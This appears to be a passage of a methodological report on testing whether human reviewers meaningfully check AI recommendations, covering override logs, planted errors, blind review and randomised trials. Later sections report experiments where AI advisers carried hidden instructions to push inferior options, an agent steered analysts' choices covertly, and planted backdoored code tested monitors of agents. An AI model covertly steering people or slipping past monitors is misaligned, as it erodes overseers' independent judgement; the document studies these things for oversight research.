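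People rarely write "I did not know how", so Singh and colleagues expect to infer the type of override from patterns in the data. Reasons chosen from a menu are even less reliable. At the Alabama hospital, the most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. Doctors there told the researchers they often anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. Asking reviewers which document settled the claim would avoid a menu.

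### Differences between reviewers

A reviewer whose override rate is far from everyone else's may be skipping checks, applying a rule differently, noticing something that colleagues miss, or just reviewing different cases. Emergency staff overrode 4% of the painkiller alerts, while rheumatologists overrode 57%. In the same data, prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 4% of the others. If rheumatologists see more patients who already take these drugs, that could explain much of the gap.

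Assigning claims to reviewers at random removes this problem, but override rates will still vary by chance. With 375 checks chosen mainly by risk, the office's reviewers override about 9% of the claims they check. Over 13 weeks, each reviewer would check 975 claims, and a typical reviewer's rate could fall between about 7% and 11% by chance. Skill is even harder to measure. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases for each bail judge, yet found their estimates too imprecise to assess any single judge's performance reliably.

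The log can also show whether reviewers treat some claimants differently. *Man and machine* cites sentencing research in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted whether judges departed from an algorithm's advice.

### Override quotas

Reviewers can meet a quota meant to prevent rubber-stamping without reading any claims. If a manager requires them to override at least 5% of recommendations, they can overturn one claim in 20 at random, with results much like reviewer B's.

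A minimum override rate of 5% does harm even if the reviewer is perfect. If the AI improves and makes only 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who finds all 10 must still overturn 40 correct recommendations to reach 50. A maximum of 5% leaves errors uncorrected when the AI gets worse. If it makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, reviewers can correct no more than half of them.

Rules made for other purposes can also set a limit on the override rate. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, an agent is ready to work with less review once it has completed enough tasks without a critical incident, its override rate is below a maximum, and people in designated roles have signed off. A team that wants its agent to pass then has a reason to approve the agent's drafts. Reviewers who approve drafts without reading them also lower the override rate, and Shahid and colleagues say that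 the protocol can't detect this.

Pressure can change reviewers' override rates without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, bail judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed. Elections differ from quotas, but both give people a reason unrelated to whether the recommendation is right to change how often they override.

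### Outcomes that nobody sees

The last field of the log, the later outcome, is often blank, and the decision itself can determine whether anyone fills it in. If the benefits office checks the income of everyone who receives rent support, it will eventually find most wrongful awards, but it will find a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals.

Suppose reviewers confirm 100 refusals, of which 10 are wrong. Four claimants appeal, and two win. The office could report that half of all appeals succeed or that only 2% of refusals turned out to be wrong. The true error rate is 10%, but the office cannot work that out from its log.

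Courts have a similar problem because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues knew how released defendants behaved, but not how detained ones would have behaved if released. They calculated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm under two extreme assumptions, that none or all of the detained defendants would have caused trouble. The share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

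The court assigned judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, and some judges were more lenient than others. The lenient judges released people whom stricter judges would have detained, so the researchers could see how such people behaved after release. For each level of risk, the researchers compared release rates and misconduct rates across judges, then extended the trend to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone.

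The benefits office could do something similar if it assigned claims at random. Suppose one reviewer awards support to 97% of a group of low-risk claimants, and later checks find that 4% of those awards were wrong. The office then knows that about 4% to 7% of the whole group were ineligible, even with no information about the 3% who were refused. If the reviewer had awarded support to only 60%, with the same 4% of awards wrong, the range would be about 2% to 42%. The method therefore needs some lenient reviewers as well as many cases.

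The Allegheny results have the same gap, because the county learned whether a family needed services only if a worker had sent the call for investigation. The high rate of services among underestimated cases supports the decisions to investigate but is not evidence about the calls that workers closed. Li and Wang (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that patients do not all get the same tests. Datasets that include only patients with complete results may therefore leave out the low-risk nodules for which avoiding a biopsy matters most.

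The random rechecks that give the benefits office's reviewers feedback would also help fill this gap if they included refusals that nobody appealed. The office could also plant recommendations it knows are wrong, or have other caseworkers decide some claims without the AI's advice.

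## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors let the benefits office test reviewers without waiting for the right answer to a claim, which it often learns late or never. The office puts a recommendation it knows to be wrong into the review queue, records whether the reviewer overrides it, and withdraws the case before any payment or letter goes out. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends this test to executives who count human oversight as a safeguard. Neely was responding to the heart-sound experiment, in which few physicians noticed that the AI was failing.

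### Running a test

The office starts by collecting real mistakes its AI has made. Reviewers' overrides are the easiest source, but they include only errors that reviewers caught. Successful appeals and random rechecks add errors that reviewers missed, and these missed errors make better tests.

Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI review tools. The best tool caught 71, and all the tools together caught 93. In all seven that every tool missed, Litvak had deleted information. People may have the same trouble. According to *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, omissions can be particularly hard to spot because the clinician has to notice what isn't there. In the benefits office, the AI might overlook a doctor's letter at the back of the file.

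The mix of planted errors affects the measured detection rate. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of misread payments and 50% of overlooked documents. If three-quarters of the planted errors are misread payments, the office will measure a detection rate of 80%. If real errors split evenly between the two kinds, the true rate is 70%. The office can plant errors in the same proportions as real ones, or score each kind separately and weight the results by those proportions.

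Next, someone builds each test from a closed claim whose correct answer the office has confirmed. For the savings transfer, they would change the names, dates and amounts, then write the refusal as the AI would have written it, with a typical confidence score and working links. A language model can help. For *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o which type of error to put into a plan for a writing task, then inspected the result by hand. They wanted errors that could plausibly come from misreading the task or reasoning incompletely. The office should have two experienced caseworkers review each claim without knowing the answer. If neither can find the error from the file, the test doesn't fairly measure how carefully people review.

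The test then enters the live queue at a random time and goes to a random reviewer. The queue should also include some correct recommendations built the same way, so that reviewers can't assume a recycled file contains an error.

A reviewer's actions on a test case must not affect a real claimant. The office can keep a list of test cases outside the review system and have the payment and letter systems check that list before issuing a payment or sending a letter. The claimant's phone number in a test case should reach the person running the test, in case a reviewer calls it.

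A planted error counts as caught if the final decision overrides the faulty recommendation. If the reviewer escalates the case, the test has to continue until the second person decides. The office should also record the reason for the override, because someone who overturns the savings-transfer refusal over a missing signature has not found the planted error.

Finally, the office tells the reviewer which claim was a test and where the evidence was, whether or not they caught the error. A day's delay does no harm. Reviewers get very little feedback on real claims, so they may learn more from this than the office does.

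### Threat image projection

Airports have run tests like this for more than 20 years. They use *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Britain regulates its use for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page by QinetiQ, the contractor that supports the scheme. The idea is older than airport screening. In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

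A typical system adds a fictional item to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without it, so the test doesn't replace the real check. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further. The system also notifies screeners when they have missed a fictional item.

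The main result is a hit rate, the share of fictional items that a screener detects. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

The data on false alarms are much poorer. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied a European airport where the system reported only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags broke a rule, such as by holding too much liquid, so rejecting them was correct. Without a false alarm rate, the airport can't tell a skilled screener from one who rejects a lot of bags. Some systems show complete stored images of bags, with and without threats, and can measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. But they work only where the screener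 can't see that the image doesn't match the real bag.

To find out whether test scores reflected real ability, Buser and colleagues compared nearly 1.2 million test results, collected from 728 screeners over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests. In the covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of those items. For each standard deviation a screener's hit rate was above average, the odds of finding an item were nearly 50% higher, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

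The scores help distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones, but they overstate how many real threats either group would find. Hit rates were higher on the fictional items than in the covert tests.

It is less certain whether the software makes screeners better. The software is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect by giving screeners more to find, and to motivate them with feedback. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people willing to report targets when targets became rare again. At the European airport, the average hit rate rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images, and the data aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

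### How many tests are enough

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their measured detection rate is 80%, but luck affects the result. For a detection rate d measured on n tests, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n).

With 50 tests and a rate of 80%, the margin is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 69% and 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests, so with 200 tests it is about 5.5 points.

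The formula fails when reviewers catch every planted error, because it then gives a margin of zero. As a rule of thumb, if a team misses none of n planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 10% for 30 errors. A team that misses one error in ten has a 4% chance of catching all 30.

Detecting a change takes even more tests. If a new screen lowered the detection rate from 80% to 70%, the office would need about 290 tests before the change and 290 after to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

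If 1% of cases are planted, someone who reviews 200 cases a week sees two planted ones a week and needs 25 weeks to reach 50. The benefits reviewers each check only 75 claims a week, so each would need more than a year. Together, the five would reach 50 in about 13 weeks. Planting 2% would halve these times but take up two and a half hours of the team's week.

Most offices will therefore have to measure the team as a whole, although an average can hide one reviewer who misses most errors. If four reviewers catch 90% of planted errors and the fifth catches 40%, the team scores 80%. A low score on a handful of tests is a reason to look at someone's files but not to penalise them. Suppose the office gave each reviewer ten tests and sent anyone who caught fewer than seven for retraining. A reviewer whose true rate is 80% would have a 12% chance of failing, and among five such reviewers there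 would be nearly an even chance that at least one would fail.

Airports can score individuals because screeners see so many bags. The average screener in the European data met 345 fictional items every six months. Buser and colleagues calculated how many of these items it took for scores to reach a given *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners.

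| Reliability | Suitable for | Tests needed per screener, first six months | Tests needed, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions that affect the person, as a minimum | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Decisions that affect the person, ideally | 357 | 728 |

The number of tests needed rose because hit rates rose. Once most screeners score close to the maximum, the test can hardly tell them apart. In the last six months, no screener encountered 728 fictional items. A reliability of 0.8 took 214 tests on average. With 1% of cases planted, a benefits reviewer would need more than five years to complete that many. This comparison is rough, since benefits reviewers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do. For cabin baggage, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer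 and Schwaninger, 2005) had already recommended pooling data and using a large, representative set of items.

### How tests go wrong

Planted errors tend to be easier to find than real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed images from an airport's own system to 83 screeners. When the researchers left out the least complex bags, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. A terrorist would probably hide a weapon in a full suitcase, and an AI is probably more likely to make a mistake in a long, untidy file. The office should therefore plant many of its errors in files like that and retire the tests that almost everyone passes. It can also estimate the detection rate for real errors by rechecking ordinary claims. If that rate is clearly lower than the rate for planted errors,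 the planted errors are probably too easy.

Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. About one in six of the airport's images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Such misalignment made screeners about 6.5 percentage points more likely to find an item, but raised the overall hit rate by only about one point because most images looked normal.

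The problem could be worse in an office, where staff can talk to each other. Companies that pay people to label data often mix in "gold" questions whose answers they know. Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini showed in 2018 that workers could identify these by pooling what they had seen, because companies reuse a limited set of questions. The benefits office should use each test only once or twice and keep building new ones. Before releasing a batch, it could ask a colleague to pick out the planted claims from an even mix of planted and real ones. If the colleague is right much more than half the time, the batch needs more work.

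Planting also makes errors more common, which can change how people review. About 36 of the 375 claims that the benefits reviewers check each week are already wrong, so four more should make little difference. But if an AI errs once in 200 cases and the office plants errors in another 2%, four out of five errors in the queue will be planted. Reviewers may then search harder, which is good for claimants, but the measured detection rate will hold only while testing continues. They may also start to override more correct recommendations.

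The remedy is to keep planting errors at a low, steady rate and monitor the false override rate. A one-hour quiz full of errors is a poor substitute, because the radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues missed far fewer cancers when cancer was common.

The most harmful failure is a test that gets mixed in with real decisions. A planted refusal could reach a family, or a planted payment could enter the office's accounts or the data that trains the next version of the AI. Using invented claimants limits the damage, as does checking daily that the number of tests withdrawn matches the number completed. The office should also avoid labelling real claims as "not a test". Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system shows it contains no fictional item.

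### What to tell staff

A testing programme can damage reviewers' trust in the office, especially if they discover it by accident. Before it starts, the office should tell them that the queue will contain planted errors, roughly how many, who will see the scores and what the scores can lead to. It needs to keep secret only which claims are tests and when they will arrive. At the European airport, screeners knew that the software monitored their performance, and the airport discussed the result of each covert test with the people involved.

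Reviewers who expect a test may be more careful than usual, so their scores could overstate how well they normally perform. But if they can't tell the tests from real claims, they have to take the same care over both, which benefits claimants. Secret testing would avoid inflating the scores only until the first reviewer received feedback.

Early results should lead to changes in workload, training or the review screen before any discipline. If four of the five reviewers miss the same planted error, the screen is a more likely cause than carelessness. Reviewers also need a way to challenge a test, since the right answer to a benefits claim is sometimes arguable.

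*Human review*, part of the AI auditing guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" among the options for checking that human review is meaningful. The organisation gives deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. This appears to test whether reviewers stick to a correct judgement under pressure, which an ordinary planted error does not. It is also harsher, because it misleads people who have just done their job well. An office that tries it should explain what happened straight away and never count the result against the reviewer.

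### Tests on language-model and agent output

Several experiments since 2025 have planted errors in language-model output, including the Qazi trial and the later trial of traffic-light ratings for physicians. In these experiments, recruited participants worked on prepared cases. The experiment on writing plans also included error-free plans for comparison, but it used different types of error for different tasks, so it is hard to tell which errors people find most difficult. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

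Anthropic's experiment with coding testers was closer to the procedure described here, because the dangerous command appeared while they were busy with other work. The 13.6% detection rate has a margin of error of only about two percentage points because there were so many testers. But each tester was tested only once, which isn't enough to judge whether any particular tester is careful.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), AI developers also employ people to review what their own agents do, but no one has published a comparable test of those reviewers. The report comes from Apollo Research, which has planted failures in records of agents' work to test the automated reviewers built by Anthropic and OpenAI. The report proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, throughout the agents' activity and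 having the developer count how many get past both the automated monitors and the people. As a precedent, it cites American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose correct results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside patients' samples.

A combined score would reveal little about the human reviewers, because most planted flaws would never reach them. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and after further automated filtering people read about 50. Anthropic would therefore also have to place some planted flaws directly among those 50. If 1% of the transcripts people read were tests, they would see one every two weeks, and reaching 50 tests would take nearly two years. At 10% it would take ten weeks, but tests would take up about five of the 50 transcripts people read each week.

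Pistillo and colleagues also want developers to plant flawed proposals among the decisions they reserve for people, such as whether to release a model, and to report how often people override them. They cite a trial in which people, 86% of the time, chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring, although that figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway. Decisions this large may come up only a few times a year, and a developer that planted one flawed proposal a year would need 30 years to complete 30 tests. To finish sooner, it would have to rehearse such decisions outside the live process, where participants would probably be more alert than usual.

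## Finding out what reviewers would have decided without the AI

Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes the office already knows about, but not how much the AI influences ordinary decisions, especially when nobody can say which answer is right. For example, benefits reviewers sometimes have to judge whether an illness will keep a claimant out of work for the next year. Suppose they agree with the AI on 190 of 200 such claims, or 95%.

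Reviewers who read each file and reached the AI's conclusion by themselves could produce that figure, but so could reviewers who would have decided 60 of the claims differently and deferred to the AI. Both teams would leave the same log, because it records only what reviewers decided after they saw the recommendation. Only the independent team gives the office a second opinion on every claim. To tell the teams apart, the office has to learn what reviewers would have decided without the recommendation, or with a different one.

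### Judgements before and after advice

If reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's, the office can count how often they change it when the AI's differs. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used this design with 94 radiographers, 54 of them students. Each participant looked for injuries in three sets of X-rays drawn at random from 21. They answered alone, then with a heat map of the areas the AI had used, and later with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 sets. Its feedback generally made participants more accurate, except when the AI was wrong or when students judged X-rays that showed an injury.

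A second look at an image can change someone's mind without any advice from the AI, and these participants saw the same images several times. The researchers asked them whether the AI had changed their minds, but people are often poor judges of what influenced them. A comparison group that looks twice without advice is a better check. If 12% of answers change to match the AI's recommendation after reviewers see it, and 3% change the same way after a second look alone, the AI accounts for about nine of the 12 percentage points.

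Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues used a comparison group in an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The 233 participants rated four options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AI advisers were neutral, and others had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. The hidden instructions multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight, yet between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful.

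People tend to stick to an answer they have already recorded, as the veterinary radiologists did. Before-and-after figures can therefore understate the AI's influence in an office where reviewers normally see its answer first.

### Blind review of a sample

In a *blind review*, someone who has not seen the AI's recommendation judges the same case. Suppose colleagues decide the 200 illness claims again without the AI and agree with its recommendations on 170. That is 85% agreement, compared with 95% among reviewers who saw the recommendations. The ten-point gap is an estimate of how much seeing the recommendation increases agreement.

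If a blind reviewer disagrees with the first reviewer on one claim, that doesn't show that the AI influenced the first reviewer, because two careful caseworkers often disagree about the same illness. The difference across the whole sample is informative, but only if the blind reviewers have similar training and as much time as the first reviewers. The office also has to hide any traces of the recommendation from the blind reviewers, including the AI's summary, its highlighted passages and the first reviewer's notes. It should draw the sample at random from all reviewed claims, not just those that someone has complained about.

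At 20 minutes each, 200 blind reviews take about 67 hours, or five hours a week for 13 weeks. The result would still be imprecise. If the blind reviewers rejected the AI's answer on 24 claims where the first reviewer had accepted it, and accepted it on four where the first reviewer had rejected it, the true gap between their rejection rates could plausibly be from five to 15 percentage points.

Blind review has little downside for claimants, because the original decision takes effect as usual and the office can correct any mistake the second reviewer finds.

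### Withholding the recommendation

Blind reviewers may be stricter or more skilled than the people they are checking. An office can avoid this problem by hiding the AI's recommendation from the same reviewers on a few randomly chosen claims. The system saves the hidden recommendations, so the office can compare how often reviewers agree with the AI with and without seeing its answer. The four unaided claims a week that help each reviewer stay in practice would work for this if the system picks them at random. The team of five would complete 200 of them in ten weeks.

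Researchers can also withhold a whole tool, but then they measure more than deference. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own agent for sorting suspicious emails. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many truly malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Part of the gain came from the agent putting the queue in order of priority, so the comparison can't show how far analysts deferred to its verdicts.

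### A court that hid its risk scores

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, withheld an algorithm's advice from the judge in some real cases. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or be arrested again. The court's version also turned the scores into a bail recommendation. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024). The judge received the scores and recommendation in a random half of the cases and only the ordinary case materials in the rest, then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a written promise to return.

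Judges agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it, and their decisions matched it in 69.9% of cases when they didn't. Seeing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points, so someone who knew only the 75.5% could greatly overestimate the algorithm's influence. Judges set cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups, so comparing only the bail rates would have suggested that the algorithm had no influence.

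The researchers also examined whether the advice improved decisions. They counted two errors: a signature bond for someone who later missed court or was arrested, and cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second error directly, but random assignment still makes it possible to compare the two groups.

In this invented example, each group has 1,000 defendants. M is the unknown number in each group who would get into trouble on a signature bond. Random assignment should make M about the same in both groups.

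| | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds | 750 | 750 |
| Of these, got into trouble (error) | 150 | 160 |
| Of these, stayed out of trouble | 600 | 590 |
| Needless cash bail (error) | 1,000 − M − 600 | 1,000 − M − 590 |
| Total errors | 550 − M | 570 − M |

Neither total is known, but they differ by 20 errors whatever M is. In the real trial, showing judges the advice did not significantly change their accuracy.

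This method can't show exactly how many errors the algorithm would have made if it had decided alone. The algorithm would have given signature bonds to some defendants for whom the judge set cash bail, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on signature bonds. The researchers could calculate only a range, but that was enough to conclude that the algorithm would have done worse than the judges. It recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, which would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. A large language model the researchers tested also did worse than the judges, though current models are much stronger.

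An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects on different people. In an earlier analysis of the same trial (2023), Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the scores made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the algorithm rated risky.

Withholding the AI's output can also lead to an underestimate of its influence, because reviewers may have learned to predict it. A judge who has read hundreds of scores may be able to guess the next one, and a benefits reviewer may learn which illnesses the AI treats as short-term.

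### Varying what the AI recommends

An experimenter can also give different people opposite advice on the same decision, instead of hiding the advice. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026) with 50 analysts who specialised in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves, and the trial tested that assumption.

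The analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. They could also suggest a one-year trial. The cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%. Along the way, each analyst had to make four choices:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
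- whether to compare how farms changed after joining, or compare members with non-members and adjust for their differences
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight

Both options were defensible each time, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to put it on either side of the board's threshold.

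A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and another set its preference on the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and they went with the agent's preference 86% of the time across the four choices.

### From agreement to the deference effect

The *deference effect* is the increase in the chance that an analyst chooses an option when the AI recommends it instead of the alternative. If an analyst chooses option A with probability a when the AI recommends A, and with probability b when the AI recommends B, the deference effect is a − b.

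With a fair coin, the agent favours A for half the analysts and B for the other half. The agreement rate is therefore

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b),

and rearranging gives

deference effect = 2 × agreement rate − 1.

An agreement rate of 86% gives an effect of 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points. If the agent had no influence, agreement would be 50% and the effect would be zero.

| Choice | Agreed with the agent | Implied deference effect |
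|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight farms | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | 81% | 62 points |
| All four | 86% | 72 points |

The agreement rates for individual choices come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The researchers' own estimate for all four, calculated directly as a − b, was also 72 points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

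If nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it, about 72% of the choices would have matched the coin however it landed. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those (14% of all choices) matched the coin by chance, which brings the total that matched to 86%.

The formula works only if the agent favours each option equally often. If it favoured A for 80% of analysts and every analyst chose A regardless, agreement would be 80%. The formula would then give an effect of 60 points, although the agent had no effect. When the groups are unequal, the researcher has to calculate a − b directly.

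This measure shows whether people choose A more often when the agent favours A, so it doesn't require a correct answer. In ordinary work, a reviewer and an AI may agree because they have read the same evidence. Here, a coin flip decides which option the agent favours, regardless of the evidence, so any difference between the two groups beyond chance comes from the agent's advice.

The 72 points can't be compared directly with the court's increase of under six points. If c is the chance of choosing A with no advice, the deference effect splits into two parts:

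a − b = (a − c) + (c − b).

When the AI recommends A, researchers can measure only a − c by withholding its advice. The tasks were also very different, because Claude Code wrote the analysis and argued for its preferences, while the judges received a set of scores.

### Views, reasons and the final recommendation

In 38 instances, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts then switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then dropped parts of it when the agent argued for other options.

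Analysts usually had no stated view for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its preference first in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The researchers estimated the difference at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's preference also had no significant effect on whether analysts' recommendations conflicted with their own estimates (23 points, p = 0.110). With only 50 analysts, these results don't rule out a real effect.

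By the time someone reviews the final recommendation, the agent may already have influenced much of the estimate behind it. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on the coin flips for the four earlier choices were right for 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If this holds up in a larger trial, reviewing only the final recommendation would miss the choices that largely determine it.

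The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this influence. Afterwards, without access to the conversation, they explained why they had chosen each option over the alternative. In these explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident in their recommendations as the rest.

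The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything, since the questions asked for reasons and someone persuaded by an argument will naturally repeat it. But Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. For the same reason, the benefits office can't measure deference by reading the reasons in its log. A reviewer who writes "the illness usually clears up within six months" may have got that from the doctor's letter or from the AI.

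### How far the trial's result applies

The agent argued harder for its preferences than an ordinary one might. It was told to treat the assigned preference as its own view, raise it when the choice came up, and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted that position. Even so, it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. The trial therefore measures deference to an agent that argues honestly for one option, and an agent without these instructions could have a smaller effect.

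Even without an assigned preference, the agent favored certain options, choosing the same set of five in 91% of the researchers' runs. Many teams using the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because it gives a striking result, and registering late weakens that protection. But it is hard to see how late registration could have produced a 72-point effect, and the researchers reported the registered estimates that were not statistically significant.

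The participants also knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Wright (2026) notes in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that experienced farmers or board members might have been less willing to follow the agent. Six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected the coin flips. According to another 凤凰网 article, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to the effect, but a trial of 50 people could easily miss moderate differences.

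### When following the AI is reasonable

A large deference effect doesn't mean that people worked badly. If two methods are equally defensible, an analyst may lose little by using the one the agent suggests. And if an agent is usually right, its suggestions deserve some weight.

The analysts who used Claude Code also seem to have done sounder technical work. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI, and six (55%) made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) who used Claude Code. The median analyst took 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so the people who avoided AI may have differed in skill or approach. Still, banning Claude Code to protect the analysts' independence could have led to more invalid results.

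Deference to the AI becomes a problem when an organisation treats a reviewer's signature as an independent judgement. The benefits office might not mind if reviewers follow the AI on how to lay out an income calculation, but it should mind if they follow it on how long an illness will last, because the claimant is relying on a person to weigh the medical evidence. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that AI agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own.

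### Scoring reliance when the answer is known

Where the office knows the right answers, it can also measure whether reviewers follow the AI in the right cases. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), both of which require a first answer from the reviewer:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the reviewer switched to the right answer.
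- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the reviewer kept the right answer.

Someone who always switches scores 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance. The dermatologists who judged skin lesions scored about 10% and 86%.

For example, suppose reviewers' first answers conflict with the AI's on 100 yes-or-no claims. The AI makes more mistakes when it can't read one of the documents.

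| | Conflicts | AI right | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI read every document | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| AI could not read a document | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The reviewers switch to the AI's answer on 40 claims, and 31 of those switches are correct. They keep their own answer on the other 60 and are right on 21 of them. Their relative AI reliance is therefore 31 of 70 (44%), and their relative self-reliance is 21 of 30 (70%). They end up with 52 right answers, but would have had 70 if they had accepted the AI's answer every time.

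Ziyang Guo and colleagues object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that measures of this kind judge people by results they couldn't have foreseen. If reviewers' only clue is whether the AI left documents unread, their best strategy is to follow the AI when it read everything and keep their own answer otherwise, which gives 54 + 24 = 78 right answers. Even an ideal reviewer using this strategy scores only 77% on AI reliance and 80% on self-reliance, because some of the AI's errors came without warning signs.

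Guo and colleagues instead split the reviewers' shortfall into two parts. The actual reviewers switched 40 times. Someone who also switched 40 times, but only on claims where the AI had read every document, would expect to get 36 of those claims right. They would also expect two right answers from the other 20 claims of that kind and 24 from the claims with an unread document, for a total of 62.

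The reviewers therefore lose 78 − 62 = 16 right answers by switching too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. They lose another 62 − 52 = 10 by switching on the wrong claims, which they call *discrimination loss*. Telling reviewers how often the AI is right in such conflicts might reduce the reliance loss, and a clear warning about unread documents might reduce the discrimination loss. To calculate either loss, the office needs enough past cases to know how often the AI is right in each situation.

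### Limits on live experiments

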